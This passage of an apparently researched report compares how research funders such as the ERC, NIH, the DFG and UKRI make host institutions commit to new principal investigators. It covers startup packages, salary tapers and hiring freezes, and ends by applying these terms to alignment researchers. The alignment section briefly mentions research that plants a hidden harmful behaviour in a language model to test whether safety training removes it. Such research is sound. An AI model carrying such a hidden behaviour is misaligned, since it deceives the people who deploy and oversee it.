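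The ERC's work programme and model agreements give no figures for how many PIs move their grants or end up in disputes with their hosts. NCP ERC describes the transfer rules but doesn't give a number either. The best evidence that PIs use their right to move grants is indirect. EPFL asks each supporting professor to take responsibility for a departing PI's students, which suggests it thinks PIs do sometimes leave.

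A count of transfers would show how mobile PIs are, but it would be a poor measure of how well the right to transfer protects them. It would combine PIs who left for a better job with those whose host had broken its promises, and it would miss those who stayed after winning more space by threatening to leave. Disputes are even harder to count, because PIs and hosts can settle them privately and the lawsuits are spread across the courts of many countries.

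### Two ways to protect a new PI

The ERC's main conditions concern who controls the work and whether the researcher can leave with the grant. Under NIH's main R00 conditions, the university gives her a faculty job that doesn't depend on the award, the usual startup package and 75% of her time for research. None of the R00 conditions gives her a similar right to take the grant with her.

Grant size explains some of this. An R00 is of limited use without the university's own investment. But an ERC PI can get up to €1.2 million for direct costs and can ask for more to get started, so she can build a group at a university that gives her only rooms and services.

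Unlike NIH, the ERC also doesn't need to compare startup packages, because the PI can see for herself whether she controls her budget and can act if she doesn't. This probably suits the ERC, whose hosts are in many countries with different pay scales and rules on permanent posts.

NIH's power is greatest before it releases the money and weakens afterwards, while the ERC PI's right to leave lasts as long as the grant. But that right is much less useful to someone who can't easily move. A PI whose partner works in Lisbon and whose two children go to school there, or one whose experiments need a telescope that only her host has, may put up with a lot before she asks for a transfer. A guaranteed job and startup package would help her even if she never moved.

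## Which fellowships make the host promise a lasting job?

An ERC host can stop employing its PI as soon as the grant ends, while an R00 host must give the researcher a tenure-track job before NIH pays any of the grant. Host commitments under national fellowships in Europe vary between these two. The strongest is in a UK scheme, where the university promises the fellow a post with no end date and takes over her salary in stages.

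### Emmy Noether groups

Germany's Emmy Noether Programme funds a researcher to lead her own junior group for six years, but her host doesn't have to give her a professorship at the end. The programme aims to make her eligible for one, according to the DFG (2021), Germany's main research funder. German academics traditionally qualify through the habilitation, a long second qualification after the doctorate. The programme lets her reach the same standard by running a group and doing some teaching.

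Under the Emmy Noether Programme, the host promises to employ the researcher while the funding lasts. The University of Münster's *Guideline* explains that applicants submit a contract or employer's declaration from the host with their proposal. At Münster, a central department signs it. A contract for the whole funding period is not automatic, and Fundit's *Emmy Noether Program*, an entry in a French directory of research funding, advises applicants to check beforehand that the university will give them one. According to Leuphana University, the DFG first approves three years and adds another three after an interim evaluation, so a cautious personnel office might prefer to offer three years and wait.

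The university takes on the group leader's salary only if it chooses to keep her after the DFG funding ends. Her main protection is that she can move, as with an ERC grant. If the university won't sign a contract that the DFG encourages, she can set up her group at another university after consulting the DFG's head office.

Some group leaders do have the prospect of a permanent post, but they negotiated it separately. The DFG accepts applications from junior professors early in their careers, even those on a tenure track, but not from those who have already passed their interim evaluation.

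### When a promised job disqualifies the applicant

By contrast, the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, excludes applicants who already have a permanent job lined up. Its University Research Fellowships date from 1983 and are for scientists with three to eight years of research experience since the doctorate. Under the eligibility rules in the Royal Society's *University Research Fellowship*, an applicant may not hold a permanent post at a university or nonprofit research organisation. This includes a proleptic appointment, which is granted now but starts later, so an applicant whose department guaranteed her a lectureship from the day the fellowship ended would be ineligible.

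The Society's fellows must apply without a guaranteed post, probably because the Society doesn't want to pay the salary of someone a university has already decided to hire. A university can still offer a post later. The Royal Society (2024) has since given hosts more detailed guidance on supporting their fellows, but supporting a fellow is a looser obligation than promising them a post.

Human Technopole, the Milan institute, required hosts to be open about an applicant's chances of a permanent position, but not to offer her one. Its *Letter of Intent from Host Institution* required the host to confirm that it and the applicant agreed completely on her terms, including those chances. If the terms changed before the grant arrived, she could lose it and have to apply again. A host could comply by telling her she had no chance of a permanent post, but she would at least know that before she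 moved.

### The open-ended post in the UK

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, launched its Future Leaders Fellowships in 2018. A fellowship lasts four years, and fellows can apply for three more. Awards have ranged from £300,000 to over £2 million. The eleventh and most recent round closed in June 2026.

That round still required a promise about the job, but UKRI described the promise in two ways. In the call, *Future Leaders Fellowships*, UKRI says a university should confirm an open-ended, independent research or innovation position that the fellow takes up during the fellowship or when it ends. UKRI's *Round 11 Guidance for Academic-hosted Applicants* (2025) asks only for "a route to" such a position. UKRI (2026) replied to applicants' questions in the spring that either was acceptable.

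An open-ended contract has no end date, though a UK employer can still make the holder redundant. If the university confirms the post, the fellow knows she has a job, whereas a "route" to the post could be a review in year five that she might fail. Both versions apply "in line with organisational employment policies and practices", so a university that puts new lecturers on probation could presumably do the same with her. The host must also review her progress every year, and she can fail to progress at any point.

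The university makes its promise in a statement of up to 1,000 words in the application. It should take the perspective of a senior figure such as a pro-vice-chancellor, a deputy head of a UK university. Reviewers consider the quality of the host's support, but UKRI tells them to ignore how much matching money the university offers, so a rich university can't simply outbid a poor one.

The fellow still needs to get the promise into her own contract. UKRI will not help with employment discussions between a fellow and her host, and it advises her to reach agreement before she accepts the post. If the contract doesn't mention an open-ended job, she might find it hard to enforce what the university promised the funder.

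If a host fails to give the expected support, or its fellows don't progress to open-ended posts, UKRI may refuse it further fellowships unless it has an acceptable justification. The guidance doesn't define an acceptable justification. Closing a department because of falling student numbers might count, but preferring another candidate probably would not. The rule doesn't apply to fellows who leave academia.

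This penalty falls on the university's future applicants and does nothing for the fellow who lost her post. A university that expects to win several fellowships in each round has a lot to lose, but one that has won a single fellowship since 2018 could break its promise and lose little.

### How the salary taper works

The funder normally pays 80% of a project's full economic cost, which includes a share of the university's buildings and administration, and the university pays the rest. For the fellow's salary, UKRI reduces its share in steps from the third year. The table uses an illustrative salary cost of £60,000 a year and ignores pay rises.

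| Year | UKRI's share | University's share | University pays each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 80% | 20% | £12,000 |
| 3 and 4 | 60% | 40% | £24,000 |
| 5 and 6 | 40% | 60% | £36,000 |
| 7 | 20% | 80% | £48,000 |
| 8, if she stays | 0% | 100% | £60,000 |

Over seven years the university pays £192,000 and UKRI pays £228,000. A flat 20% share would have cost the university only £84,000, but its annual payment would then have jumped from £12,000 to £60,000 in year eight. Under the taper, each increase is £12,000. By year seven the university already budgets for most of her salary, so a finance director has much less to gain by letting her go.

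The university can't pay its share from other parts of the grant, and it doesn't get more of the fellow's time as it pays more. UKRI expects her to spend all her working time on the fellowship, apart from up to six hours a week on other work that helps her career. She has the right to refuse if the department wants to fill those hours with extra teaching.

The taper could also discourage a university that is short of money. In this example, the first four years cost it £72,000 and the last three cost £120,000. The host takes part in the renewal, so a department that regretted its promise could give only weak support to funding years five to seven. At renewal, UKRI again expects the host to confirm the open-ended post and its growing share of the salary, so it can check the promise a second time while it can still withhold money. UKRI typically caps the renewal at £567,000 of full economic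 cost because it expects the host to be paying for more by then.

Some hosts have different terms. UKRI (2024) dropped the taper for Catapults, a network of UK technology centres that help companies develop new products. Companies and charities apply through a separate call, and UKRI expects companies to contribute some of their own money, depending on their size and the type of research.

### Limits on applications per host

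A funder can also limit how many people each host nominates. NIH lets an institution nominate at most two people for its Early Independence Award, and UKRI introduced limits for all universities in the seventh round of its Future Leaders Fellowships, in 2022. The sixth round had received more than 800 applications and taken a year longer than planned, according to *Evaluation of the Future Leaders Fellowship scheme* (Motsi-Omoijiade, Francombe and colleagues, 2024), a study of the first six rounds that UKRI commissioned from the research institute RAND Europe.

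UKRI's *Future Leaders Fellowships Round 11* (2026) sets each university's limit according to how many full-time-equivalent research staff it entered in the UK's 2021 national research assessment.

| Research staff | Universities | Applications allowed | Extra places for clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2,000 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,400 to 1,999 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 1,000 to 1,399 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 600 to 999 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
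| 400 to 599 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| Under 400 | 95 | 2 | 1 |

If every university used its ordinary allowance, the funder would receive just under 500 applications. Clinicians could add up to 170, and eligible research institutes have no limit. Smaller universities may submit more applications relative to their size, with one per 50 research staff at a university with 100 and one per 250 at a university with 2,500.

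The limits did spread applications more widely. *Inclusive selection and support for the Future Leaders Fellowship scheme* (Jonsas and Mellors-Bourne, 2023), another study for the funder, found that large research-intensive universities supplied a smaller share of applications in the seventh round. It drew on 99 statements from hosts about their selection procedures, 24 interviews at 12 hosts and a survey answered by 438 applicants. It had no data yet on whether the limits changed who won.

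Limits move much of the competition inside the university. For the 2026 round, Oxford's Department of Engineering Science set an internal deadline of 15 December 2025, six months before the funder's deadline and before the funder had announced the round (*UKRI Future Leaders Fellowships*). Applicants first had to find a permanent academic, at associate professor level or above, to host them. Someone with no contacts in the department would have needed to start looking in the autumn.

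### How well hosts have kept the promise

Motsi-Omoijiade and colleagues concluded that the scheme was working well overall, but found that support from hosts varied a lot, even between departments of the same university. Some hosts had cut fellows' teaching and paid for doctoral students. In about a quarter of the interviews, the evaluators heard of hosts that had not supported their fellows properly. The complaints included heavy teaching, too much administration and difficulty getting resources. They interviewed few people, so this share is only a rough indication.

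The evaluators also found that the fellowship's terms conflict with the usual requirements for promotion. Universities promote people partly for teaching and administration, and the fellowship spares a fellow most of both. If her "route to" an open-ended post goes through an ordinary promotion committee, her protected research time could count against her. Six hours a week may be enough to build a teaching record, but she would have to plan for it from the start.

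UKRI can check at any time that a host has supplied the resources it promised. In practice it relies on fellows to tell it when a host falls short, and recognises that its influence is limited. Some fellows saw barriers to moving elsewhere because they assumed a transfer would involve a lot of paperwork and they would have to show how their host had failed them. An ERC grantee can transfer without showing that the host has failed them.

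There seems to be no published count, for any round, of fellows who took up an open-ended position at their host. The UKRI evaluation plan included a quasi-experimental comparison of fellows with similar people who did not hold the fellowship, and the evaluators expected to report on the scheme's impact in 2024, but those results do not appear to be public. The first fellows are only now reaching the end of their seven years, but a university may give them the open-ended position earlier, so a useful partial count was possible some time ago.

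The nearest comparison is with the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the EU's programme for training researchers and helping them move between countries. Two years after their fellowships, 33% of former fellows in academia had a permanent contract, according to the European Commission's *End of fellowship surveys reveal career paths of MSCA alumni*. The share was 43% among experienced researchers and 13% among former doctoral researchers. Half of those in academia had contracts of three years or less, while 82% of those in large companies had permanent contracts. Many of these people were more junior than a Future Leaders Fellow, so the 43% for experienced researchers is the fairer baseline, though still a rough one.

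### Whom hosts put forward

The argument for requiring a lasting post is that it makes the university decide early whether to keep the researcher. Without the requirement, a university could employ her at a discount for seven years and then let her go, when she has a team that depends on her and fewer jobs are open to someone so senior. Under the UKRI rule, a department that has no room for her ought to say so before she applies.

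But this gives hosts a reason to be cautious about whom they put forward. Motsi-Omoijiade and colleagues found that universities screened applicants partly because they had to commit to open-ended contracts, and so could support only a few. One host's representative said universities looked for people with "more to offer above and beyond the kind of traditional training needs". A strong researcher in a subject the department doesn't teach could easily lose to a weaker one who fills a gap in its staffing.

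Fellows reported that, in response to the rules, some universities gave priority to applicants who had no permanent post, while others accepted only those who already had one. If the applicant already has a permanent post, the promise commits the university to nothing new. UKRI allows people with permanent posts to apply if they can show that they are not yet independent and that the fellowship would differ from their current job. In the example above, the funder would then pay £228,000 towards a salary that the university already owed, although the university would lose most of her teaching. The Royal Society's ban on permanent posts prevents this, as NIH's no-offset rule prevents a similar saving on startup packages. Such cases would also inflate any count of fellows with open-ended posts, unless the count left out those who had one at the start.

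It is hard to tell how much of the screening is due to the job requirement. Some universities screened applicants for their own purposes before UKRI limited the numbers, which suggests that the cost of the promise mattered. But universities also screen for fellowships without a guaranteed post. The Oxford School of Anthropology and Museum Ethnography's *Royal Society University Research Fellowships* gives an internal deadline of 16 June 2026 for applications due on 9 September, to manage the school's capacity to support applicants.

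Jonsas and Mellors-Bourne found that applicants in the seventh round broadly matched the pool of eligible researchers in gender, ethnicity and disability, though they were less balanced by discipline and institution. This eases concerns about some kinds of bias, but a university could still choose a representative group of people it had always meant to hire. A better test would be to follow the nominees who narrowly missed a fellowship. If their universities gave most of them open-ended posts anyway, the requirement added little, but if most of them left, it probably secured jobs that would not otherwise have existed.

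The EU is piloting a scheme in which the host openly chooses the researchers. Under Choose Europe for Science, part of the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, institutions bid for money to recruit postdocs, and researchers then apply to them directly. The hosts must offer "pathways to long-term prospects", according to the European Commission's *MSCA funds 16 projects to strengthen long-term research careers in Europe*. This requirement is looser than either of UKRI's versions. The Commission chose 16 projects from 58 proposals and expected the first job advertisements between September 2026 and early 2027. The next call opens on 8 December 2026, long before anyone will know whether the first postdocs got lasting jobs.

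## Do host commitments change careers, and when do they fail?

About nine in ten K99 holders go on to an R00. Holders funded by the National Cancer Institute have later won major grants at twice the rate of the strongest group of rejected applicants. But these results don't show how much the host contributed, because universities offer the most to people they already rate highest, who might have done well anywhere.

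### What a startup package costs

The most useful breakdown by field is more than twenty years old. Ehrenberg, Rizzo and Jakubson (2003), in *Who Bears the Growing Cost of Science at Universities?*, surveyed US department chairs in summer 2002 and received 572 replies. The table shows the average package for a new assistant professor, in 2002 dollars. Research-intensive universities are those in the top group of a national classification based largely on outside research funding.

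| Field | Private, research-intensive | Private, other | Public, research-intensive | Public, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and astronomy | $396,000 | $148,000 | $321,000 | $169,000 |
| Biology | $403,000 | $200,000 | $308,000 | $173,000 |
| Chemistry | $489,000 | $221,000 | $441,000 | $210,000 |
| Engineering | $390,000 | $152,000 | $214,000 | $113,000 |

Spending depended more on the type of university than on the field. Private research-intensive universities spent about twice as much on a new biologist as other private universities did. The differences between fields were not statistically significant. Some of the averages are based on few replies, such as those from nine physics departments at private research-intensive universities. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 80% since 2002, so $403,000 then is equivalent to more than $700,000 now.

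More recent figures come from medical research. In *Sex Differences in Institutional Support for Junior Biomedical Researchers*, Sege, Nykiel-Bub and Selk (2015) analysed the packages of 219 new faculty members who applied to two New England grant programmes between 2012 and 2014. The median package was $678,000 overall, $811,000 for basic scientists, who work with cells, molecules or animals, and $210,000 for clinical researchers, who study patients. Hosts in the top quarter for NIH funding gave a median of $830,000, compared with $376,000 in the bottom quarter. One of the programmes asked institutions to choose the applicants, so the figures may be a little high.

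Chemists sometimes hear of startup packages above $2 million. In response, *The median chemistry professor startup package may be less than 1 million* (Chemjobber blog, 2017) cites a survey by the trade magazine C&EN. The magazine approached 192 new assistant professors, and 111 replied, 85 of them from research-intensive universities.

A new professor can end up with less to spend than the start-up package's stated total. In a survey by the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE, 2019), packages at engineering colleges expired after two to five years, though most colleges had a process for requesting an extension. *Negotiating an academic start-up package and job offer* (Caromile and Segarra, 2025) advises candidates to ask whether the university will reclaim or "tax" unspent money, and whether it will charge laboratory renovations to the package. If a $700,000 package has to cover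 $150,000 of building work, and the university takes back $100,000 left unspent at the deadline, the researcher gets $450,000 for research.

### Packages for men and women

Sege and colleagues found a median package of $889,000 for men and $350,000 for women. About 40% of the men reported more than $1 million, compared with 12% of the women.

Part of this gap arises because a third of the women, but only 15% of the men, were in clinical research, where packages are small. Among basic scientists alone, the median was $980,000 for men and $585,000 for women, so women received about 60% as much as men, compared with 39% overall. The gap also persisted within institutions. At the five with more than ten applicants each, the median was $850,000 for men and $483,000 for women. Years since the final degree explained almost none of the variation.

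The data don't show why. Women may have asked for less, worked in cheaper areas of basic science or received lower opening offers. The sample came from one organisation's programmes in one region, and the applicants reported the figures themselves.

*Gender Differences in Faculty Experience with Start-up Packages* (Höfrová, Moore and colleagues, 2024) found that male faculty at one US public university were significantly more likely than women to have secured laboratory space, money for students or postdocs, and a stated number of years of funding in their agreements. Such terms help make a host's promise specific enough to enforce.

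Grants with public rules and outside reviewers seem to treat applicants more evenly than startup packages, which researchers negotiate privately with a chair or dean. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that women submitted 34% to 38% of applications for ERC Starting Grants between 2015 and 2020 and succeeded at the same rate as men.

This exposes another gap in NIH's no-offset rule. If a department usually offers men $900,000 and women $500,000, a woman with an R00 could receive $500,000, and the chair could point to several colleagues who received the same amount.

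### How long a university takes to recover the money

*Economics of New Faculty Hires in Basic Science* (Dorsey, Van Wuyckhuyse et al., 2009) followed the income and costs of 25 basic scientists at the University of Rochester's medical school over seven years. The group won $99.7 million in outside grants, according to Inside Higher Ed, but its expenses exceeded what the funders paid by $39.9 million. Rochester covered the difference, about $1.6 million per scientist or 40 cents per grant dollar, from its endowment and fundraising. Some of the 25 joined late in the period and had little time to win grants, so the gap would presumably have narrowed later.

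Universities take a long time to recoup what they spend on new faculty, even when a hire goes well. At the University of Arizona's medical school, the recruits who brought in the most money had to stay for well over ten years to repay the initial central investment, according to *Timing of revenue streams from newly recruited faculty*. Inside Higher Ed's *Survival Factor* describes a study of science and engineering faculty which estimated that recovering startup costs, which can be as high as $1.5 million, can take up to ten years. Professors in these fields stay at a university for a median of about eleven years, so many leave around the time the university breaks even.

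Universities also fund research themselves for reasons other than grant income, such as prestige and attracting good colleagues and students. Ehrenberg and colleagues calculate that the share of research spending that universities covered themselves rose from 11.2% in 1970–71 to 20.7% in 1999–2000. Startup packages contributed to the rise. A new scientist rarely arrives with a grant, so the university typically can't recover the cost of her package through indirect cost payments.

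Students bear some of the cost of what universities promise new researchers. At private universities, each extra $10,000 per professor that the university spent on research from its own funds was associated with about half a student more per professor and $165 more in annual tuition. At public universities, it was associated with about an eighth of a student more per professor and no clear change in tuition. Ehrenberg and colleagues describe these effects as surprisingly small.

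### How many K99 holders find a host

Woitowich, Hengel and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees*, traced K99 holders through NIH's public records. NIH made 3,456 K99 awards outside its own laboratories between 2006 and 2021, and 2,701 of them (78%) had led to an R00 by the end of 2022. However, 426 of the people without an R00 had received their K99 in 2020 or later and might still have been looking for a job. Excluding them gives a fairer figure of 89%.

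The other 329 had received the K99 by 2019 and had almost certainly lost the R00. Nobody has published an account of where they all went. Some may have taken a faculty job abroad, or one in the US that didn't need the R00. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* (Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues, 2024) found that the roughly 10% of NCI's K99 holders who never applied for an independent NIH research grant had typically gone into industry, moved to an institution outside the US or failed to get a tenure-track post. So the share of K99 holders who wanted a US host and couldn't find one is probably well below 11%.

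In records for 2007 to 2017 that a researcher obtained under freedom of information law, 60% of Black K99 holders reached the R00, compared with 77% of white holders and 76% of Asian holders. The figure for Black holders is probably based on a small number of people.

R00 holders have worked at 357 institutions, but 10% of those institutions hired 46% of R00 holders. The 25 institutions with the most NIH funding received 45% of K99 awards and hired 32% of R00 holders. Those of the 25 that hired any averaged about 38 each, compared with about six at each of the other hosts. Massachusetts General Hospital hired the most, with 60, and 70% of those 60 had held their K99 there.

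The concentration affects how well NIH can enforce its conditions. Program officials can compare a new package from Massachusetts General or the University of Michigan with dozens of earlier ones. But 116 institutions had hired only one R00 holder each, so NIH would have had no earlier R00 packages from them to compare.

### Does the host make the difference?

Woitowich and colleagues also modelled how long R00 holders took to win a major NIH grant, such as an R01. After adjustment for gender and the host's NIH funding, those who stayed at their K99 institution won one at about 71% of the rate of those who moved. Women also took longer, as did researchers whose host was outside the 25 best-funded institutions.

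These differences add up. Men who moved to one of the best-funded hosts waited a median of 4.6 years from the start of the R00 for a major grant, and 85% eventually won one. Women who stayed at a less well-funded host waited a median of 7.4 years, and 60% won one. Tenure decisions usually come after six or seven years. Even in the fastest group, the median wait lasted more than a year and a half beyond the end of a three-year R00. In most cases, the host probably paid for the laboratory in the meantime.

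Woitowich and colleagues suggest that people who stay may receive smaller startup packages, since a university has less need to compete for someone it already employs, but they had no data on packages to test this. Reviewers might also doubt that someone who works near a former mentor is independent.

Schmidt and colleagues compared four groups of NCI applicants, most of whom had had at least five years to win further grants.

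| Group | Applied for an independent NIH research grant | Won an R01 or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| K99 holders | 89.8% | 65.6% |
| Rejected K99 applicants whose proposals reviewers discussed | 55.9% | 32.4% |
| Rejected K99 applicants whose proposals reviewers did not discuss | 47.7% | 18.6% |
| Holders of an ordinary NIH postdoctoral fellowship | 38.1% | 20.7% |

Much of the gap arises because K99 holders were more likely to apply for a grant than people whose K99 applications were discussed but rejected. Postdocs usually can't apply, so applying is a rough sign that someone has an independent job. Among those who applied, about 73% of K99 holders and 58% of the rejected group won an R01 or equivalent. If the rejected group had applied as often as the K99 holders and kept its 58% success rate, about 52% of it would have won one, and the gap would have shrunk from 33 percentage points to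 about 14. This is a rough calculation because the extra applicants might have been weaker, but it suggests that having the job matters at least as much as what comes with it.

The K99 award didn't speed up recipients' path to a first R01 or equivalent grant. They took a median of ten years from their doctorate, the same as rejected applicants whose proposals reviewers had discussed. But of 193 former holders who answered a survey, 95% said the K99 had helped them compete for an independent position.

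### Why a raw comparison overstates the effect

Suppose a university hires 100 new scientists, 50 strong and 50 average. It gives 50 of them large startup packages and 50 small ones. Because it can partly tell who is strong, 40 of the large packages go to strong hires. A large package raises anyone's chance of a major grant by ten percentage points.

| | Large package | Small package |
|---|---|---|
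| Strong hires | 40, with a 70% chance each | 10, with a 60% chance each |
| Average hires | 10, with a 40% chance each | 40, with a 30% chance each |
| Expected grant winners | 32 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Success rate | 64% | 36% |

Comparing the two columns would make a large package appear to add 28 points, nearly three times the real effect. Comparing strong hires only with other strong hires would give the right answer, but the university judged hires on interviews, references and unpublished results, which rarely appear in a dataset.

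The same problem affects the comparison of K99 holders with rejected applicants. NCI's reviewers scored applications partly on the research plan, and that score was the best predictor of who got funded. People who write better research plans probably also win more R01s.

One way around this is to compare applicants just either side of the funding cut-off. NCI reviewers give scores from 10 (the best) to 90, and between 2010 and 2017 NCI typically funded applications that scored 30 or better. Applicants who scored 29 and 31 were probably about equally good, so a difference in their later careers would mostly be due to the award. Schmidt and colleagues didn't make this comparison. Their "discussed" group mixes near misses with applicants who fell well short. The comparison would be messy, though, because many near misses reapply, and 40% of NCI's K99 awards went to resubmitted applications.

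Even a clean comparison at the cut-off would measure the effect of the whole award, including the R00 money and the prestige. To isolate what the host adds, researchers need cases where the host's promise changed and little else did. If a funder began to require 75% research time in one scheme and left a similar scheme alone, researchers could compare how grant success changed in each. A funder that reviews offers could also compare what universities first proposed with what it finally approved. The Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a US medical research charity, made 241 career awards between 1995 and 2005 and approved the recipients' job offers and startup packages, according to its *Academic Tenure Track Offer Letters*.

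A lottery would show most clearly whether startup money changes careers. NIH could give an extra $100,000 in startup money to half of all new R00 holders, chosen at random. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who win a major grant, by the usual statistical standards, would take about 385 people in each half. Universities hired about 198 R00 holders a year in the period Woitowich and colleagues studied, so enrolment would take nearly four years and the extra money would cost about $38 million. The results would arrive several years after that. There seems to be no such study of startup packages or protected time, which isn't surprising given the cost and the wait.

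The evidence on retention is thinner still. *Predictors of early faculty attrition at one Academic Medical Center* found that more than a third of new faculty at a public US medical school left within three years. Those who spent more than half their time on patients, or who felt that their chair took little interest in their development, were more likely to leave. The share of time they had for research made no difference. The sample included many clinicians who may never have wanted a laboratory, so it is weak evidence about R00 holders. But it suggests that a chair's attention, which host letters mention only as "mentoring", may matter more than funders assume.

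Many hosts could produce better evidence from their own records. *Measuring the Startup Journey and Academic Productivity* (2020) tracks research faculty hired at Children's Mercy, a paediatric hospital, between 2014 and 2018. The typical recruit submitted a first research project within three months and published 2.9 papers a year. If hospitals published such records alongside the size of each package, readers could at least see whether spending and output rise together.

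### When the host runs short of money

Federal grants pay for much of the research at US hosts, so a federal cut can hurt a researcher's grant and her host at the same time. The University of Rochester (2025) gets $361 million of its $488 million annual research budget, about 74%, from the federal government, and describes this reliance as a vulnerability.

In February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay indirect costs at a flat 15% to every institution, but federal courts blocked the change. Because the R00's annual cap includes indirect costs, the change would have given researchers more to spend on research but left their universities less able to house it. At a university with a 55% rate, the researcher's share would have risen from about $161,000 a year to $217,000, while the host's fell from $88,000 to $32,000.

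Universities have absorbed a smaller cut before. The average indirect cost rate at private research universities fell from over 60% in 1983 to about 55% in 1997. Ehrenberg and colleagues explain that administrators generally made up the loss from university funds, because cutting research support would have alienated the faculty. That fall cost a university about $50,000 for every $1 million of direct costs, whereas a fall from 55% to 15% would cost it $400,000. Few universities could cover that for long, and packages for people they haven't hired yet are among the easiest to cut.

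Medical schools have another reason to break promises of protected research time. *Paving the physician-scientist career path* reports that by 2024 many academic medical centres had shifted their business models towards income from patients. Each day a doctor spends in the laboratory then costs the centre clinic income, which makes a promise of 75% research time more expensive to keep.

Harvard paused staff and faculty hiring in March 2025, and several other US universities announced freezes that spring. For a K99 holder who doesn't yet have an offer, a one-year freeze could use up half the time she has to find a host. It breaks no promise to her, since the R00 conditions protect her only once a university wants to hire her. Even an institute that will wait for her interview results can't help if universities have cancelled the vacancies.

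There seems to be no public count of K99 holders who had a faculty offer withdrawn. Such cases would be easy to miss because NIH may never learn of an offer that falls through before the university applies for the R00, and a researcher who is still looking for work has good reason to keep quiet.

The New Journal's *A Chance to Do Their Work* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a stranded K99 holder, a postdoc with a version of the award meant to increase diversity in science. The funder, NIH, terminated his award on 17 April 2025, nine months after he received it and with four years of funding left. He recalled the head of his laboratory telling him, "You've got three months to find a new job." K99 holders, unlike R00 holders, can lose their jobs when the grant ends, because they are usually postdocs paid from the award.

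The same month, another K99 holder filed a court declaration in a lawsuit over NIH's grant terminations. *Declaration of UAW Member 12 Amanda Perez* (Perez, 2025) describes an award under MOSAIC, NIH's diversity version of the K99, with a start notice from August 2023. The two-year K99 phase would normally have ended in the summer of 2025, so Perez might have expected to be settling terms with a host that spring.

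NIH has since given people more time to apply for a K99, though its notices give reasons other than hiring freezes. In June 2025, NIH (2025) allowed some applicants up to three more application rounds because of delays to submission, peer review and awards between January and May. In January 2026, it announced another extension because of the previous autumn's government shutdown. NIH's *Notice of Correction to Notice of Temporary Extension of Eligibility* (2026) then clarified who qualified. Both extensions are for people who don't yet have a K99, so they don't give current holders more time to find a host.

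An NIH exception dated 28 May 2025 (Seger, 2025, *NIH Updates K99/R00 Flexibility, Civil Rights Terms, and Gain-of-Function Research*) was more useful to stranded researchers. Until 31 July 2026, anyone whose mentored career award had ended prematurely since 1 January 2025 could apply for another. Applicants still had to meet all the other rules, including the K99's four-year limit on postdoctoral experience, so many former K99 holders probably had too much experience to qualify again.

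Many UK universities forecast deficits in 2025 and cut staff. The cuts come as the earliest holders of UKRI's Future Leaders Fellowships have reached the years when the salary taper leaves the host paying 60% to 80% of their salaries. UKRI's promise of a lasting job depends more on the university's finances than the ERC's narrower promises do. A university in deficit has good reason to keep an ERC PI while her grant lasts, but if it is cutting staff, it has to decide in the grant's final year whether to keep her after the grant ends.

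## What would an equivalent promise contain for an alignment researcher, and is it worth asking for?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. One researcher might plant a hidden harmful behaviour in a language model and test whether ordinary safety training removes it. Another might try to prove that a training method leads to safe behaviour under certain assumptions. Neither needs a laboratory bench, so the letter a department chair writes for a new biologist would be little use to either.

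AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, according to *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a statement of aims from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. Universities and nonprofits do much of the rest. One of the larger nonprofits is FAR.AI, a Berkeley institute with more than 30 staff (*Research Scientist*, a job advertisement). Governments employ alignment researchers too, and in 2026 members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded a nonprofit called Resolution with researchers from another nonprofit, Timaeus. Some researchers have no host. The researcher who wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* some years ago was self-employed, made about $90,000 a year and set his own agenda.

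In AI safety, the nearest counterpart to a new PI is a research lead, who sets a research agenda and directs others on it, with or without an academic post. All seven parts of the host commitment apply to her, but several need new content.

### Salary and starting money

Few alignment hosts outside universities have anything like a tenure track. The closest substitute is a written guarantee of several years' salary that doesn't depend on any one grant. Three years would match the length of the R00 and outlast most project grants. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), from the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), offered money for single projects of six months to two years.

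Alignment funding can change quickly. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* describes an earlier period when funders had money to spare and then, within a month or two, had more promising applications than they could pay for. A lead whose grant ended then could have lost her income for reasons unrelated to her work.

A "permanent" job would not protect an alignment researcher much, because US employers can usually dismiss staff at short notice. The host would need to promise a specific amount in its letter, such as 36 months of salary, and agree to pay her whatever remains if it closes her programme early.

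The startup package becomes a seed grant that she can spend on any question within her agenda. Open Philanthropy offered something close to this in 2025, but mainly to academics. New faculty and people seeking faculty jobs could apply for funding to start a lab. A lead who wanted to start a team at an existing nonprofit had to apply in the same category as people founding whole institutes, with more checks and a higher bar. So she would have found it harder to get startup funding than a new assistant professor with the same ideas.

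A version of the no-offset rule would keep the host from shrinking the seed grant when a lead wins money of her own.

### Compute, model access and security

For an alignment researcher, the equivalent of laboratory space is compute, which includes processors, cloud credits and paid model access. Fellowships for newcomers give a rough idea of how much one person needs. Anthropic's four-month fellowship comes with about $15,000 of compute a month, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026). SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* offers up to $30,000 for each three-month project, or up to $10,000 a month.

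A promise of "adequate compute" would be as hard to enforce as a promise of "appropriate facilities". A sum of money is better, though the amount of compute it buys can shrink. IntuitionLabs, which tracks cloud prices, found that the provider Runpod raised its price for an hour on an H100 (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October 2026. A monthly allowance of $10,000 would have bought about 3,040 hours in August but only 2,510 in October. If the host promises hours instead of dollars, the host bears the risk of price increases.

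Anyone can pay to use a company's released models through its API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model, and anyone with enough processors can run an open model, though money alone does not buy access to every model. Most company fellows work with these same tools. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public APIs, and OpenAI's safety fellows get API credits but no access to internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. For this kind of work, an independent host with enough money can match what the companies give their fellows.

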